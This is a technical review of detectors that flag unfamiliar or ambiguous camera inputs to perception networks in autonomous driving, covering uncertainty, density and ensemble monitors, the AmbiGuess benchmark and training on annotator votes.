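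Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, mostly because they also measure features irrelevant to the difference. When the team used the OOD images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUC-ROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what the car will encounter can't choose them beforehand.

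Detectors that rely on uncertainty also missed many unfamiliar images. The team tested 14 networks on three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, with the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed. When the score was the highest softmax probability, an average of 66.5% of the OOD pictures also passed. In a smaller experiment, a network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

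Most of this evidence concerns unfamiliar objects. The experiments used photographs of single objects, textures, plants and animals, along with a little text, and none used driving data. The conclusion still applies quite directly to ambiguous inputs, because it depends on what the scores measure and not on the particular images.

### Familiar inputs reported as unfamiliar

A detector based on uncertainty makes the opposite mistake and reports an ambiguous input as OOD. In the example with two classes, a detector that uses the highest class probability flags the midpoint first, because that probability is 50% there and can't be lower for any input. An input of −10 practically never occurs in the training data, but the detector lets it through because it is so much closer to one class that the probability of that class exceeds 99.9999%. A density detector lets the midpoint through and flags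 −10.

When they chose their test data, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) noted in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that large datasets tend to have more classes and so more ambiguous images, which have high classification uncertainty without being out-of-distribution. They didn't measure the size of this problem.

Li and colleagues tested uncertainty-based detectors in 2025 on ImageNet pictures for which human annotators had found several valid labels. These pictures come from the same collection as the training images, so they are in-distribution. On average, the networks were more uncertain about them than about other in-distribution pictures. The detectors separated them from pictures of unknown classes with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.6, not far above chance.

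A picture with several valid labels differs somewhat from the picture of the person behind the parked car. If a photograph shows a laptop on a desk, "desk" and "laptop" are both correct, and the only question is which one the dataset recorded. The person behind the car is either standing beside the bicycle or astride it, and the picture doesn't show which. Both cases count as class ambiguity, but a second camera would settle only the case of the person.

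Distinguishing unusual inputs from ambiguous ones matters when engineers collect flagged frames for the next training set, because labelling the ambiguous ones is largely wasted effort. The distinction may matter less on the road, where the classifier's answer is unreliable in both cases and the car should perhaps slow down either way.

Standard benchmarks for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can influence people to choose monitors that miss ambiguous inputs. These benchmarks count every familiar image as normal, so an alarm on an ambiguous familiar image is a false alarm, even if the classifier's answer was wrong. A detector that ignores ambiguous inputs therefore scores better than one that reacts to them. This is one reason to judge monitors by the errors they catch.

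### Why the proposed improvements don't remove the problem

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies for OOD detectors. They focused on unfamiliar inputs, but the same remedies are relevant to ambiguous ones.

Larger models trained on more data learn more features and usually detect OOD images better, but the gains on difficult images were slow. For the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, the oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC-ROC, and the best real detector did worse. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that detection improves as classification accuracy rises to a basic level, but that raising accuracy further with more sophisticated training can make detection worse. The combination of model and detection method alone explained over 20% of the variation in results,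 so a detector that works well on one network may do badly on another.

A larger model can help with an ambiguous input only where a smaller one failed to detect a detail, such as the edge of a pedal beside a parked car.

Hybrid detectors combine a feature-based score with an uncertainty-based one so that each might catch what the other misses. Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to the highest softmax probability. The sum worked better than either score alone on pictures of textures for some models, but offered no clear advantage on the other two datasets. An ambiguous but familiar input gets a normal Mahalanobis score and an abnormal softmax score. An unfamiliar object that the classifier mistakes for a truck gets an abnormal Mahalanobis score and a normal softmax score. The two inputs can have the same total, so engineers cannot tell from the sum which problem they have.

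Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a collection of OOD examples as well as the normal data. The training loss is

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term rewards correct labels on normal images. The second rewards predictions on the outliers x′ that are close to u, which gives every label equal probability, and α sets the weight of this term. In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure improved the detection of most datasets with new classes, though not of handwritten digits, which probably differed too much from the outliers used in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, because the network had learned to make uncertain predictions on a wide range of images.

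The method also leaves the monitor unable to tell unknown objects from perfectly ambiguous inputs, because the classifier gives unknown objects an even split, which is also the correct answer to a perfectly ambiguous input. A separate "anything else" class avoids this confusion, but the person behind the parked car doesn't belong in it, because "person" and "rider" are both already classes.

Ensembles, in which several networks examine the same image, deserve a closer look because they can separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

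entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement (mutual information) estimates epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both predict 50/50, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one predicts 99/1 and the other 1/99, the total is still 1 bit, but disagreement accounts for about 0.92 bits. A monitor that uses disagreement to find OOD inputs will therefore let an ambiguous input pass if the networks make similarly uncertain predictions. Li and colleagues point out that disagreement also becomes less useful for finding OOD inputs as the training set grows, because more data makes the networks' predictions more alike, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

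Models that learn the density of whole images don't depend on a classifier, but *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists several studies in which the density from a deep generative model was an unreliable sign that an input was out-of-distribution (OOD). Li and colleagues illustrate one reason with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If the model learns the frequency of each breed, it can treat any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, although both are familiar animals. Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Though trained only on ImageNet, it often accurately restored noisy pictures of textures it had never encountered. This result undermines the assumption behind reconstruction detectors that models restore unfamiliar images poorly.

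### A response to the argument

In the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*, the independent researcher Balachandran (2026) treats Li and colleagues' argument as complementary to a different problem, which arises when testers build a benchmark badly. It is unclear whether anyone has published a direct rebuttal.

The preprint began with a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUC-ROC of 0.326, well below chance, at recognizing memos as an unknown class. Both the classifier's training data and the examples of normal documents used to set up the detector contained memos. The detector therefore ranked the supposedly unknown memos as more normal than ordinary test documents in about two comparisons out of three. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the models, the score rose to 0.911.

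Memos aren't ambiguous, but the accident shows how strongly familiarity determines these scores. The testers had declared memos to be a problem, and a classifier with access to the labels separated them perfectly from the other documents, so the features contained the information needed to identify them. The detector still ranked memos as normal because the training data was full of similar examples.

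Correcting the benchmark did not close the gap that Li and colleagues found between their oracle and real detectors. Across 19 corrected tests on seven datasets, a classifier with access to the labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUC-ROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without the labels matched it. Balachandran regards this difference as the same gap.

### Monitors tested on driving data

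OOD detectors can still perform well on the tasks engineers built them for. Some of the best recent results on road images come from Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. The team used four vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on a wide variety of images that can serve many purposes without retraining. The four included CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description.

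Their monitor computes the foundation model's features for every image used to train the car's perception system and fits a density model to them. During operation, it computes the same features for each camera frame and raises an alarm if their density is too low. It needs no access to the perception network, which is useful if a supplier keeps its details secret.

The normal images came from the Cityscapes validation set. For semantic shift, here meaning objects absent from the training data, the team used real road hazards from the Lost and Found dataset and artificial objects inserted into Cityscapes images. For covariate shift, the team used fog, rain, snow, night and lens flare. Two further datasets, one recorded in India, combined new objects with a different appearance. The table compares the best foundation-model monitor, Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow, against two older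 methods applied to a network that segments street images. One uses the entropy of the network's predictions, and the other, GradNorm, uses how much training on a given input would adjust the network.

| Problem images | Shift | Entropy (AUC-ROC) | GradNorm (AUC-ROC) | Grounding DINO with flow (AUC-ROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards | Semantic | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Inserted objects | Semantic | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
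| Dense artificial fog | Covariate | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Artificial rain | Covariate | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The foundation-model monitor was less reliable when the change was subtle. At a threshold that let 95% of normal images pass, it missed 36% of images with light fog and 35% of those taken in real rain, but none with dense fog. A density score would be expected to behave this way, because light fog changes the features only a little.

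The tests cover semantic, covariate and combined shift but include no set of ambiguous inputs. Cityscapes contains people and vehicles that annotators disagreed about, but here they are part of the normal images. If the monitor had reacted to them, it would have done worse in the tests. The monitor also computes one score for the whole frame. A person whose legs are hidden takes up a small part of an otherwise ordinary street scene, so the frame's features would probably change very little.

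Keser and colleagues also checked whether unusual frames are the ones on which perception fails. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images and discarded the frames that their monitor scored as most unusual. One network's mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones, was 43.6% on all frames and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The monitor's score is therefore related to errors, but discarding three quarters of the frames improved the result by only about six percentage points. Much of the error remained in frames that the monitor scored as relatively normal, although the experiment doesn't show how much of it was due to ambiguity.

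In April 2026, another group presented a benchmark that covers more kinds of detector. The group tested nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. These included density, distance and reconstruction detectors, and some based on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Distance detectors did best overall, closely followed by density detectors. Results for the other two kinds varied more from test to test.

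The benchmark generated its problem images automatically, using three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes designed to cause errors. All seven change how a scene looks but not what it means. A pedestrian in artificial rain is still a pedestrian, and the car should respond mostly as before. The ranking therefore helps an engineer choose a detector for bad weather or tampered images, but it provides no evidence about how the nine detectors would score a clear, dry picture of someone who might be riding a bicycle or standing next to it.

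## A test of sixteen monitors on ambiguous images

Density and distance detectors should in theory miss ambiguous inputs that resemble their training data. Weiss and colleagues tested this on small images of digits and clothes in a 2022 preprint, revised in 2023. They compared sixteen monitors, and most of those that were best at recognising unfamiliar images were among the worst at recognising ambiguous ones. This result depends heavily on how they trained the networks.

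The team built its own generator, AmbiGuess, because the test needed thousands of ambiguous images and MNIST contains only a handful. The usual ways of making difficult test images, such as adding noise, don't help because they are meant to leave the correct label unchanged. Other generators search for images near one model's decision boundary, but those images are not necessarily ambiguous.

### Why the generator must not use a monitor

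A simple way to collect ambiguous images would be to generate many and keep those on which a classifier has high softmax entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues did something similar in 2021 to make AmbiguousMNIST, a set of blended digits. They filtered and sorted the images by two uncertainty scores, entropy and mutual information.

If testers picked ambiguous images by their softmax entropy and used them to compare monitors, the test would be circular. A monitor based on softmax entropy would do well because any ambiguous image it misses would never have entered the test. Weiss and colleagues therefore ruled out using the monitored networks or any monitor's score to generate images. They also wanted the images to be varied, and each one to come with a probability for every label.

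### How AmbiGuess makes an image

AmbiGuess uses an autoencoder that compresses each image into two numbers, so every image becomes a point on a plane. The decoder can turn any point into an image, including points where no training image lies. If the 3s form one cluster and the 8s another, a point between them should decode into an image that could be either digit.

When an autoencoder is trained on all ten digits, other digits often lie between the two being combined. In one example from the paper, a straight line from the 0s to the 7s runs through the 4s. AmbiGuess avoids this by training a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes.

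It also pushes the two clusters apart. The testers choose a target distribution, for instance one bell-shaped cluster around (−3, 0) and another around (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. Every round of training then has three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct the training images.
2. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the codes of real images from points drawn from the target distribution.
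3. The encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator cannot distinguish from those points.

After successful training, the codes follow the target distribution and leave the area around (0, 0) almost empty. Images decoded from that area are likely to be ambiguous.

The discriminator also provides the labels. For a point z and a class c, AmbiGuess treats its output as an estimate of p(z|c), the density of that class's cluster at z. If the two classes are equally common, then

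P(c₁|z) = p(z|c₁) / [p(z|c₁) + p(z|c₂)]

Outputs of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore give a label of 60% for the first class and 40% for the second.

To get varied images, AmbiGuess lays a grid over the area between the clusters and drops every cell whose centre is not ambiguous enough. It samples more often from cells where a small step on the plane changes the decoded image a lot. A final filter discards images whose two label probabilities are too far apart.

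The team trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST, and did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags. It kept an autoencoder only if the discriminator was close to guessing (40 to 60% correct) at telling real codes from target points, and favoured the right class for over 90% of ordinary images. The second check shows that the labels are usually right for clear images, but it is weak evidence that an image labelled 60/40 is really that ambiguous.

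Each dataset has 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 ambiguous test images. In the test images, the probabilities of the two labels differ by at most 0.25, so the more likely label has a probability of at most 62.5%. This range includes the person with the hidden legs, at 60 to 40, but excludes an 80 to 20 case, even though being wrong one time in five is still a problem for a car. The test therefore covers only strong ambiguity, which should be the easiest kind to detect from predicted probabilities.

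### Whether the images are really ambiguous

Networks trained on both ordinary and ambiguous images assigned the correct label to 53% of the ambiguous digits and 51% of the ambiguous clothes, about as expected when two labels are nearly equally likely. Weiss and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, top-pair accuracy, which is the share of images for which the network's two most likely labels are the two classes in the blend. Top-pair accuracy was 95% for digits and 87% for clothes.

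The team inspected 300 random images from each dataset. It found few bad digits, but one was a 0 that most people would see as a 0, even though a barely visible line inside it had led the discriminator to give a high probability to 1. Many of the clothing images were overlays of two items, such as a shoe and a bag. The team acknowledged that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most of these classes and left a systematic study with human judges to future work.

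AmbiGuess still compared well with AmbiguousMNIST, in which 37% of the supposedly ambiguous test images had unambiguous labels. Networks chose the correct label for 72.5% of the AmbiguousMNIST images and 53.3% of the AmbiGuess digits. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks had trained on different ambiguous images in each case.

Four years after the preprint, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) published a human study of AmbiguousMNIST in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. About six people annotated each image. Annotators disagreed to some extent on 80.5% of the AmbiguousMNIST images, but also on 39.6% of the ordinary MNIST digits, so some of this disagreement comes from the format or from carelessness. More worryingly, the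 majority answer differed from the original label for about 33% of the AmbiguousMNIST images, compared with about 3% of the ordinary digits.

There appears to be no comparable study of the AmbiGuess images. Their labels also come from a neural network, so they may differ from human judgement in a similar way.

### How the monitors scored

The team monitored four kinds of network: a simple convolutional network, a fully connected one, and two deeper designs called ResNet-50 and DenseNet. It trained each of them five times, always on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images. Each monitor then had to separate ordinary test images from four kinds of problem input:

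- ambiguous images from AmbiGuess
- corrupted versions of ordinary images
- adversarial images made with four different attacks
- invalid images, meaning clothes shown to a digit classifier and digits shown to a clothes classifier

Eleven of the sixteen monitors use the network's predictions. Four of these read the softmax probabilities of a single prediction, four use Monte Carlo dropout, and three use an ensemble of 20 networks. A twelfth, Dissector, trains a small classifier on each layer of the network and checks how far the layers support the final prediction. Another is an autoencoder that measures reconstruction error. The remaining three compare the network's hidden activations with those from training, an approach called surprise adequacy. One uses density, another the Mahalanobis distance, and the third a ratio of distances to the nearest training examples in the predicted class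 and in other classes.

The table gives the AUC-ROC of eight of the monitors. "Fashion" stands for Fashion-MNIST.

| Monitor | Ambiguous, MNIST | Ambiguous, Fashion | Invalid, MNIST | Invalid, Fashion | Corrupted, MNIST | Corrupted, Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average prediction | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
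| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Surprise, distance ratio | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Surprise, density | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

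Softmax entropy tied for the best score on both ambiguous digits and ambiguous clothes, and it takes almost no computation. The other three scores based on a single softmax prediction were within 0.01 of it. An ensemble of 20 networks did no better. The ensemble's mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, was much less useful for ambiguous clothes than the entropy of their average prediction.

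For invalid and corrupted images, the monitors' ranking largely reversed. The Mahalanobis monitor scored 0.98 and 0.95 on invalid images, compared with 0.79 and 0.74 for softmax entropy. On adversarial images, Mahalanobis scored 0.94 and 0.86, and softmax entropy 0.79 and 0.61. One exception was the density monitor, which was the worst on ambiguous images but also mediocre on invalid and corrupted digits. The autoencoder detected clothes shown to a digit classifier almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on digits shown to a clothes classifier. The team suggests that an autoencoder trained on complex images also learns to reconstruct simpler ones.

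Since no monitor did well on everything, Weiss and colleagues recommend using several different ones. An engineer could run softmax entropy and the Mahalanobis monitor together, with separate alarms. If each passes 95% of ordinary frames, the pair will raise false alarms on 5 to 10% of them, but the engineer can see which alarm went off, which hints at the kind of problem.

The monitors that did best on ambiguous images use softmax probabilities, so they work only with classifiers. They don't apply to a network that directly outputs a steering angle, for example. The team hoped to study ambiguity in such networks later.

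The appendix of Weiss and colleagues' paper has a separate table of AUC-ROC values for each of the four network designs, but the averages are identical in all four tables and only the standard deviations differ. This looks like an error in preparing the tables. The team reports consistent findings across the four designs, but readers can't confirm this from the tables and would have to use the public code and data.

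### What a score below 0.5 means

The density monitor's score of 0.17 is much worse than chance. In about 83% of random pairs of one ambiguous and one ordinary digit, the monitor rates the ambiguous digit as more normal. Any threshold low enough to flag most ambiguous digits would also flag nearly all ordinary ones.

Weiss and colleagues take the low scores as confirmation that these monitors detect only out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. That explains a score near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.17. One possible reason is that ambiguous inputs can lie where density is highest, as in the earlier example with two overlapping classes. The way the team made the images may also have contributed. The training set combined 20,000 blends with 60,000 ordinary images, so a quarter of it probably came from AmbiGuess. Decoders also tend to produce smooth, average-looking shapes without the quirks of real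 handwriting. The blends may therefore have been more alike than real digits, which would lead a density monitor to rate them as very normal. The same smoothness could make them easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Nobody seems to have tested either effect.

Reversing the density monitor, so that it raises the alarm when an image looks too normal, would make it better at detecting ambiguous images but worse at detecting corrupted ones. Its AUC-ROC would be 0.83 for digits and 0.84 for clothes on ambiguous images, but only 0.27 and 0.26 on corrupted images. There is also no reason to expect ambiguous images of pedestrians to look more typical than clear ones.

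### Networks that had never trained on blends

The biggest limitation is that the team trained every monitored network on ambiguous images from the same generator as the test images. They did this so that the test images would be in-distribution and any uncertainty would come mainly from their ambiguity. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect, but a network in a car has usually not had such training.

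The team also trained networks on ordinary images only. It did not report how the sixteen monitors performed on these networks, but it did report their predictions for the ambiguous images:

| Dataset | Training images | Two likeliest labels are the right pair | Average entropy, ambiguous images | Average entropy, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary and ambiguous | 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.15 |
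| MNIST | Ordinary only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary and ambiguous | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary only | 0.14 | 1.05 | 0.33 |

When trained without ambiguous images, the network found the right two digits for only about a third of the digit blends, and the right two garments for one in seven clothing blends. Random guessing would find the right pair once in 45 tries. A system that returned the two most likely labels as a prediction set would have been wrong most of the time.

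The entropy was still about seven times as high for ambiguous digits as for ordinary ones, and about three times as high for ambiguous clothes. An entropy monitor might therefore have flagged many of the blends even though the labels were wrong. But the deeper networks were less uncertain. A DenseNet trained only on ordinary digits had an average entropy of 0.31 on ambiguous digits, compared with 0.96 after mixed training. These figures appear to be in bits, in which case an even split between two labels would give 1.

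For networks trained only on ordinary images, the blends are unfamiliar as well as ambiguous, so distance and density monitors might catch them. The two-class example suggests this for ambiguous inputs that are rare in training. The published comparison can't confirm it because it includes monitor scores only after mixed training.

Mixed training barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images, which fell from 97.4% to 97.0% for digits and stayed at 88.4% for clothes. For road images, the hard part would be obtaining realistic ambiguous examples with trustworthy label probabilities. Most street datasets keep only one label per object, and *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing annotators' votes in this way forces a model to be falsely confident on ambiguous examples.

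### Later tests on real data

Nobody appears to have repeated the sixteen-monitor comparison on road images, with an object detector or in a driving system. Some later work on uncertainty has kept to blended digits, including *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). Both train on AmbiguousMNIST together with ordinary MNIST, so they don't show what happens when the blends are left out of training. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares a new method for choosing which test inputs to examine first with 23 others, but only on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial inputs.

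The closest test on real photographs, Singh and Pakrashi's *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), is less encouraging about softmax probabilities. They used two collections of images that several people had labeled. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 51 raters each, and FER+ has faces whose expressions up to ten people judged. They trained eight networks on one label per image and compared the networks' confidence and entropy with the disagreement among the raters. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures order the images identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was between 0.24 and 0.55.

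In 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight networks chose the same label but the human raters disagreed with each other. The CIFAR-10H figure probably overstates the problem. If each of 51 raters makes a careless mistake on 1% of images, about 40% of unambiguous photographs will have at least one dissenting vote. Eight networks can also agree on "cat" while each gives it a probability of only 0.55, and an entropy monitor would detect that uncertainty. The correlations are better evidence because they use the probabilities, although noise in the votes will have lowered them somewhat.

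A rank correlation can't be converted into an AUC-ROC, so these results don't directly contradict the 0.97 for ambiguous digits. The photographs range from clear to very ambiguous, with many mild cases, while AmbiGuess included only near-even splits. The networks here also learned from single labels, without an extra set of blends. Both differences make the photographs a better guide to what a camera on a car would record.

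Training a model on all of the annotators' votes may help it detect ambiguous inputs. *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation* (2026) tested this with motion-sensor recordings of people exercising. At low to middle ambiguity thresholds, the model was better than its baseline on all four datasets at detecting ambiguous repetitions and naming the two relevant classes. At one threshold it detected more of the ambiguous repetitions, but on two datasets it also raised more false alarms.

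Penquitt and colleagues collected votes for KITTI and Cityscapes that make a similar experiment on road images more practical, but they did not test any monitors.

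## Estimating ambiguity from the model's predicted probabilities

Softmax entropy detected blended images of digits and clothes well but correlated only loosely with human disagreement about real photographs. How well a monitor based on it works in a car depends on how closely the network's probabilities match the true probability of each label, and on how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

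### Predictive entropy and what it leaves out

Predictive entropy, −Σ q_c log₂ q_c, measures how evenly a network spreads its softmax probabilities q_c over the labels. With three labels, the maximum is 1.58 bits. The prediction for the person with the bicycle, about 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.45 for "rider" and less than 0.01 for "car", has an entropy of 1.02 bits. A prediction of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 for a clear pedestrian has an entropy of 0.16 bits. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 bits would flag the person with the bicycle but not the clear pedestrian.

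The entropy score doesn't depend on which labels share the probability. An even split between "car" and "van" gives 1 bit, as does an even split between "pedestrian" and "rider", although the vehicle would probably drive the same way for a car as for a van. The score also doesn't show why the network is undecided. The image may lack the information needed to decide, or the network may have trained on too few images of bicycles.

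### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions plus the mutual information between the label and the network that made the prediction. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is how much knowing which network made the prediction would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. The table shows three cases with two networks and two labels.

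| Network A, "person" | Network B, "person" | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so a monitor that uses only the total entropy gives all three the same score. When both networks predict 50/50, their predictions match, and the formula attributes the whole bit to ambiguity. It attributes none of the bit to ambiguity when the networks give opposite labels a probability of 1. In that case, the training data were compatible with two ways of classifying the picture, and more data might rule one out.

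### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Running several networks on every frame takes time and memory that a vehicle may not have. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, proposed a way to get two separate scores from a single network. After training, engineers fit one bell-shaped cluster per class to the network's features. During operation, the monitor takes two steps:

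1. It computes the density of the new image's features under these clusters. If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar, and the monitor disregards the softmax probabilities.
2. If the density is normal, it computes the softmax entropy. High entropy means that the image is ambiguous, and low entropy means that it is clear.

The order matters because softmax entropy is informative only for familiar images. Ambiguity is a property of P(c|x), and the training data provide no estimate of P(c|x) for images that never occur in them. The network still outputs probabilities for such an image, but they can be anything. If a car carried only one of the two networks that assign probability 1 to opposite labels, its monitor would compute an entropy of zero and miss the disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have about the same total entropy but an ensemble disagrees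 clearly more about one of them, at least one of its networks must have a lower softmax entropy on that input than on the other. A monitor that checked entropy first would accept some unfamiliar objects as clear and report others as ambiguous.

A density score can't detect both unfamiliar and ambiguous images, because clear and ambiguous images often have similar densities. Multiplying it by a score based on the predicted probabilities, like adding the two in a hybrid detector, hides whether a low result comes from ambiguity or unfamiliarity. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) multiplies the probability that the label is correct if the image is familiar by the probability that the image is familiar. An ambiguous image with values of 0.55 and 1 scores 0.55, and an unfamiliar one with values of 0.99 and 0.56 scores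 about the same.

The density step fails if the network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, as with the dogs that looked like cats. Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between images:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower bound stops different images from having the same features, and the upper bound stops a tiny change in an image from changing its features much. To encourage both, the team used a network with residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances.

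The main demonstration used ordinary and ambiguous digits as familiar images and pictures of clothes as unfamiliar ones. The ambiguous digits came from AmbiguousMNIST, whose labels are often doubtful. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothes ranged from low to high. Feature density separated clothes from digits in the regularized network, but not in two older designs without this regularization.

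The team also tested the density score on photographs of unknown classes. The table gives AUC-ROC values from 2021. The ensembles had five networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and three networks for ImageNet.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | Ensemble, total entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
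| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O (difficult unknown objects) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The single network matched the ensemble on easy tasks, but on ImageNet-O every score performed close to chance. The separation was more useful for choosing new training images. The team drew from a pool that contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, repeatedly adding to the training set the images that a score ranked as most uncertain. Selection by density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images. Selection by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%, because softmax entropy is also high for ambiguous digits, from which the network learns little.

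Later tests of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty were less favourable. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, and it was the worst at separating ordinary photographs from mildly corrupted ones, with an AUC-ROC of 0.675. The best method, a Mahalanobis detector, had also trained on corruptions of the same strength, and it lost its lead on stronger ones. Detecting mild corruption is also a different problem from detecting unknown classes, so the result casts doubt on this density score but not on the reason for checking first whether an input is familiar. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, still implements the method with the same two scores.

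### Why the probabilities can be wrong

Most classifiers learn from one label per image, with the loss −log₂ q_y, where q_y is the probability the model gives to the recorded label y. Suppose 60% of annotators call a picture "person" and 40% call it "rider", and the dataset keeps only the majority label, "person". Predicting 60/40 then gives a loss of 0.74 bits and predicting 99/1 gives 0.01, so training pushes the network towards 99/1.

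The alternative is to use the annotators' shares p_c in the loss, which becomes −Σ p_c log₂ q_c. The prediction of 60/40 then has a loss of 0.97 bits, the lowest possible, and the prediction of 99/1 has a loss of 2.67 bits.

A single label per image can still reflect ambiguity if it comes from one randomly chosen annotator. If 60% of annotators would label each of many similar pictures "person", about 60% of those pictures would get that label, and the average loss would be lowest when the model predicts a 60/40 split. Majority voting removes this variation. A large network can also memorize each picture's label, which makes it overconfident even when the labels of similar pictures vary.

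None of these losses can capture contextual ambiguity. Annotators asked only to name the object will all label the stop sign on the billboard "stop sign", so a network trained on their votes should be confident too.

A network that steers directly from the camera image has no class probabilities, only a steering angle. Suppose drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left half the time, at −10°, and on the right the other half, at +10°. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, 0°, which leads straight into the obstacle. Engineers can make the network output a variance σ² along with the mean μ and train it with the loss

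(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

For this obstacle, the loss is lowest at μ = 0° and σ = 10°. The large variance is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that there are two good angles and that their average is a bad one.

The variance can also be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites a 2022 finding that some models output the same variance for all such inputs. *HybridFlow* (2025) presents a newer method for predicting numbers. On three datasets, the correlation between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates was the lowest or nearly the lowest among the methods compared. Low correlation doesn't prove that either estimate is right, and it is unclear how the method would perform on steering angles.

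### Training on the annotators' votes

The most direct remedy for overconfident labels is to train the model on the distribution of annotators' votes. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a standard dataset for this with roughly 50 votes per photograph.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained the same network with different kinds of label on 80% of these photographs and tested it on the rest. One alternative, label smoothing, gives the same small probability to each class other than the assigned one, for every image. Mixup blends pairs of training images along with their labels. The table shows averages over ten runs. The entropy correlation measures how closely the ranking of photographs by the network's entropy matches their ranking by annotator disagreement. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence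 and accuracy.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Entropy correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.29 | 0.070 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.25 | 0.098 |
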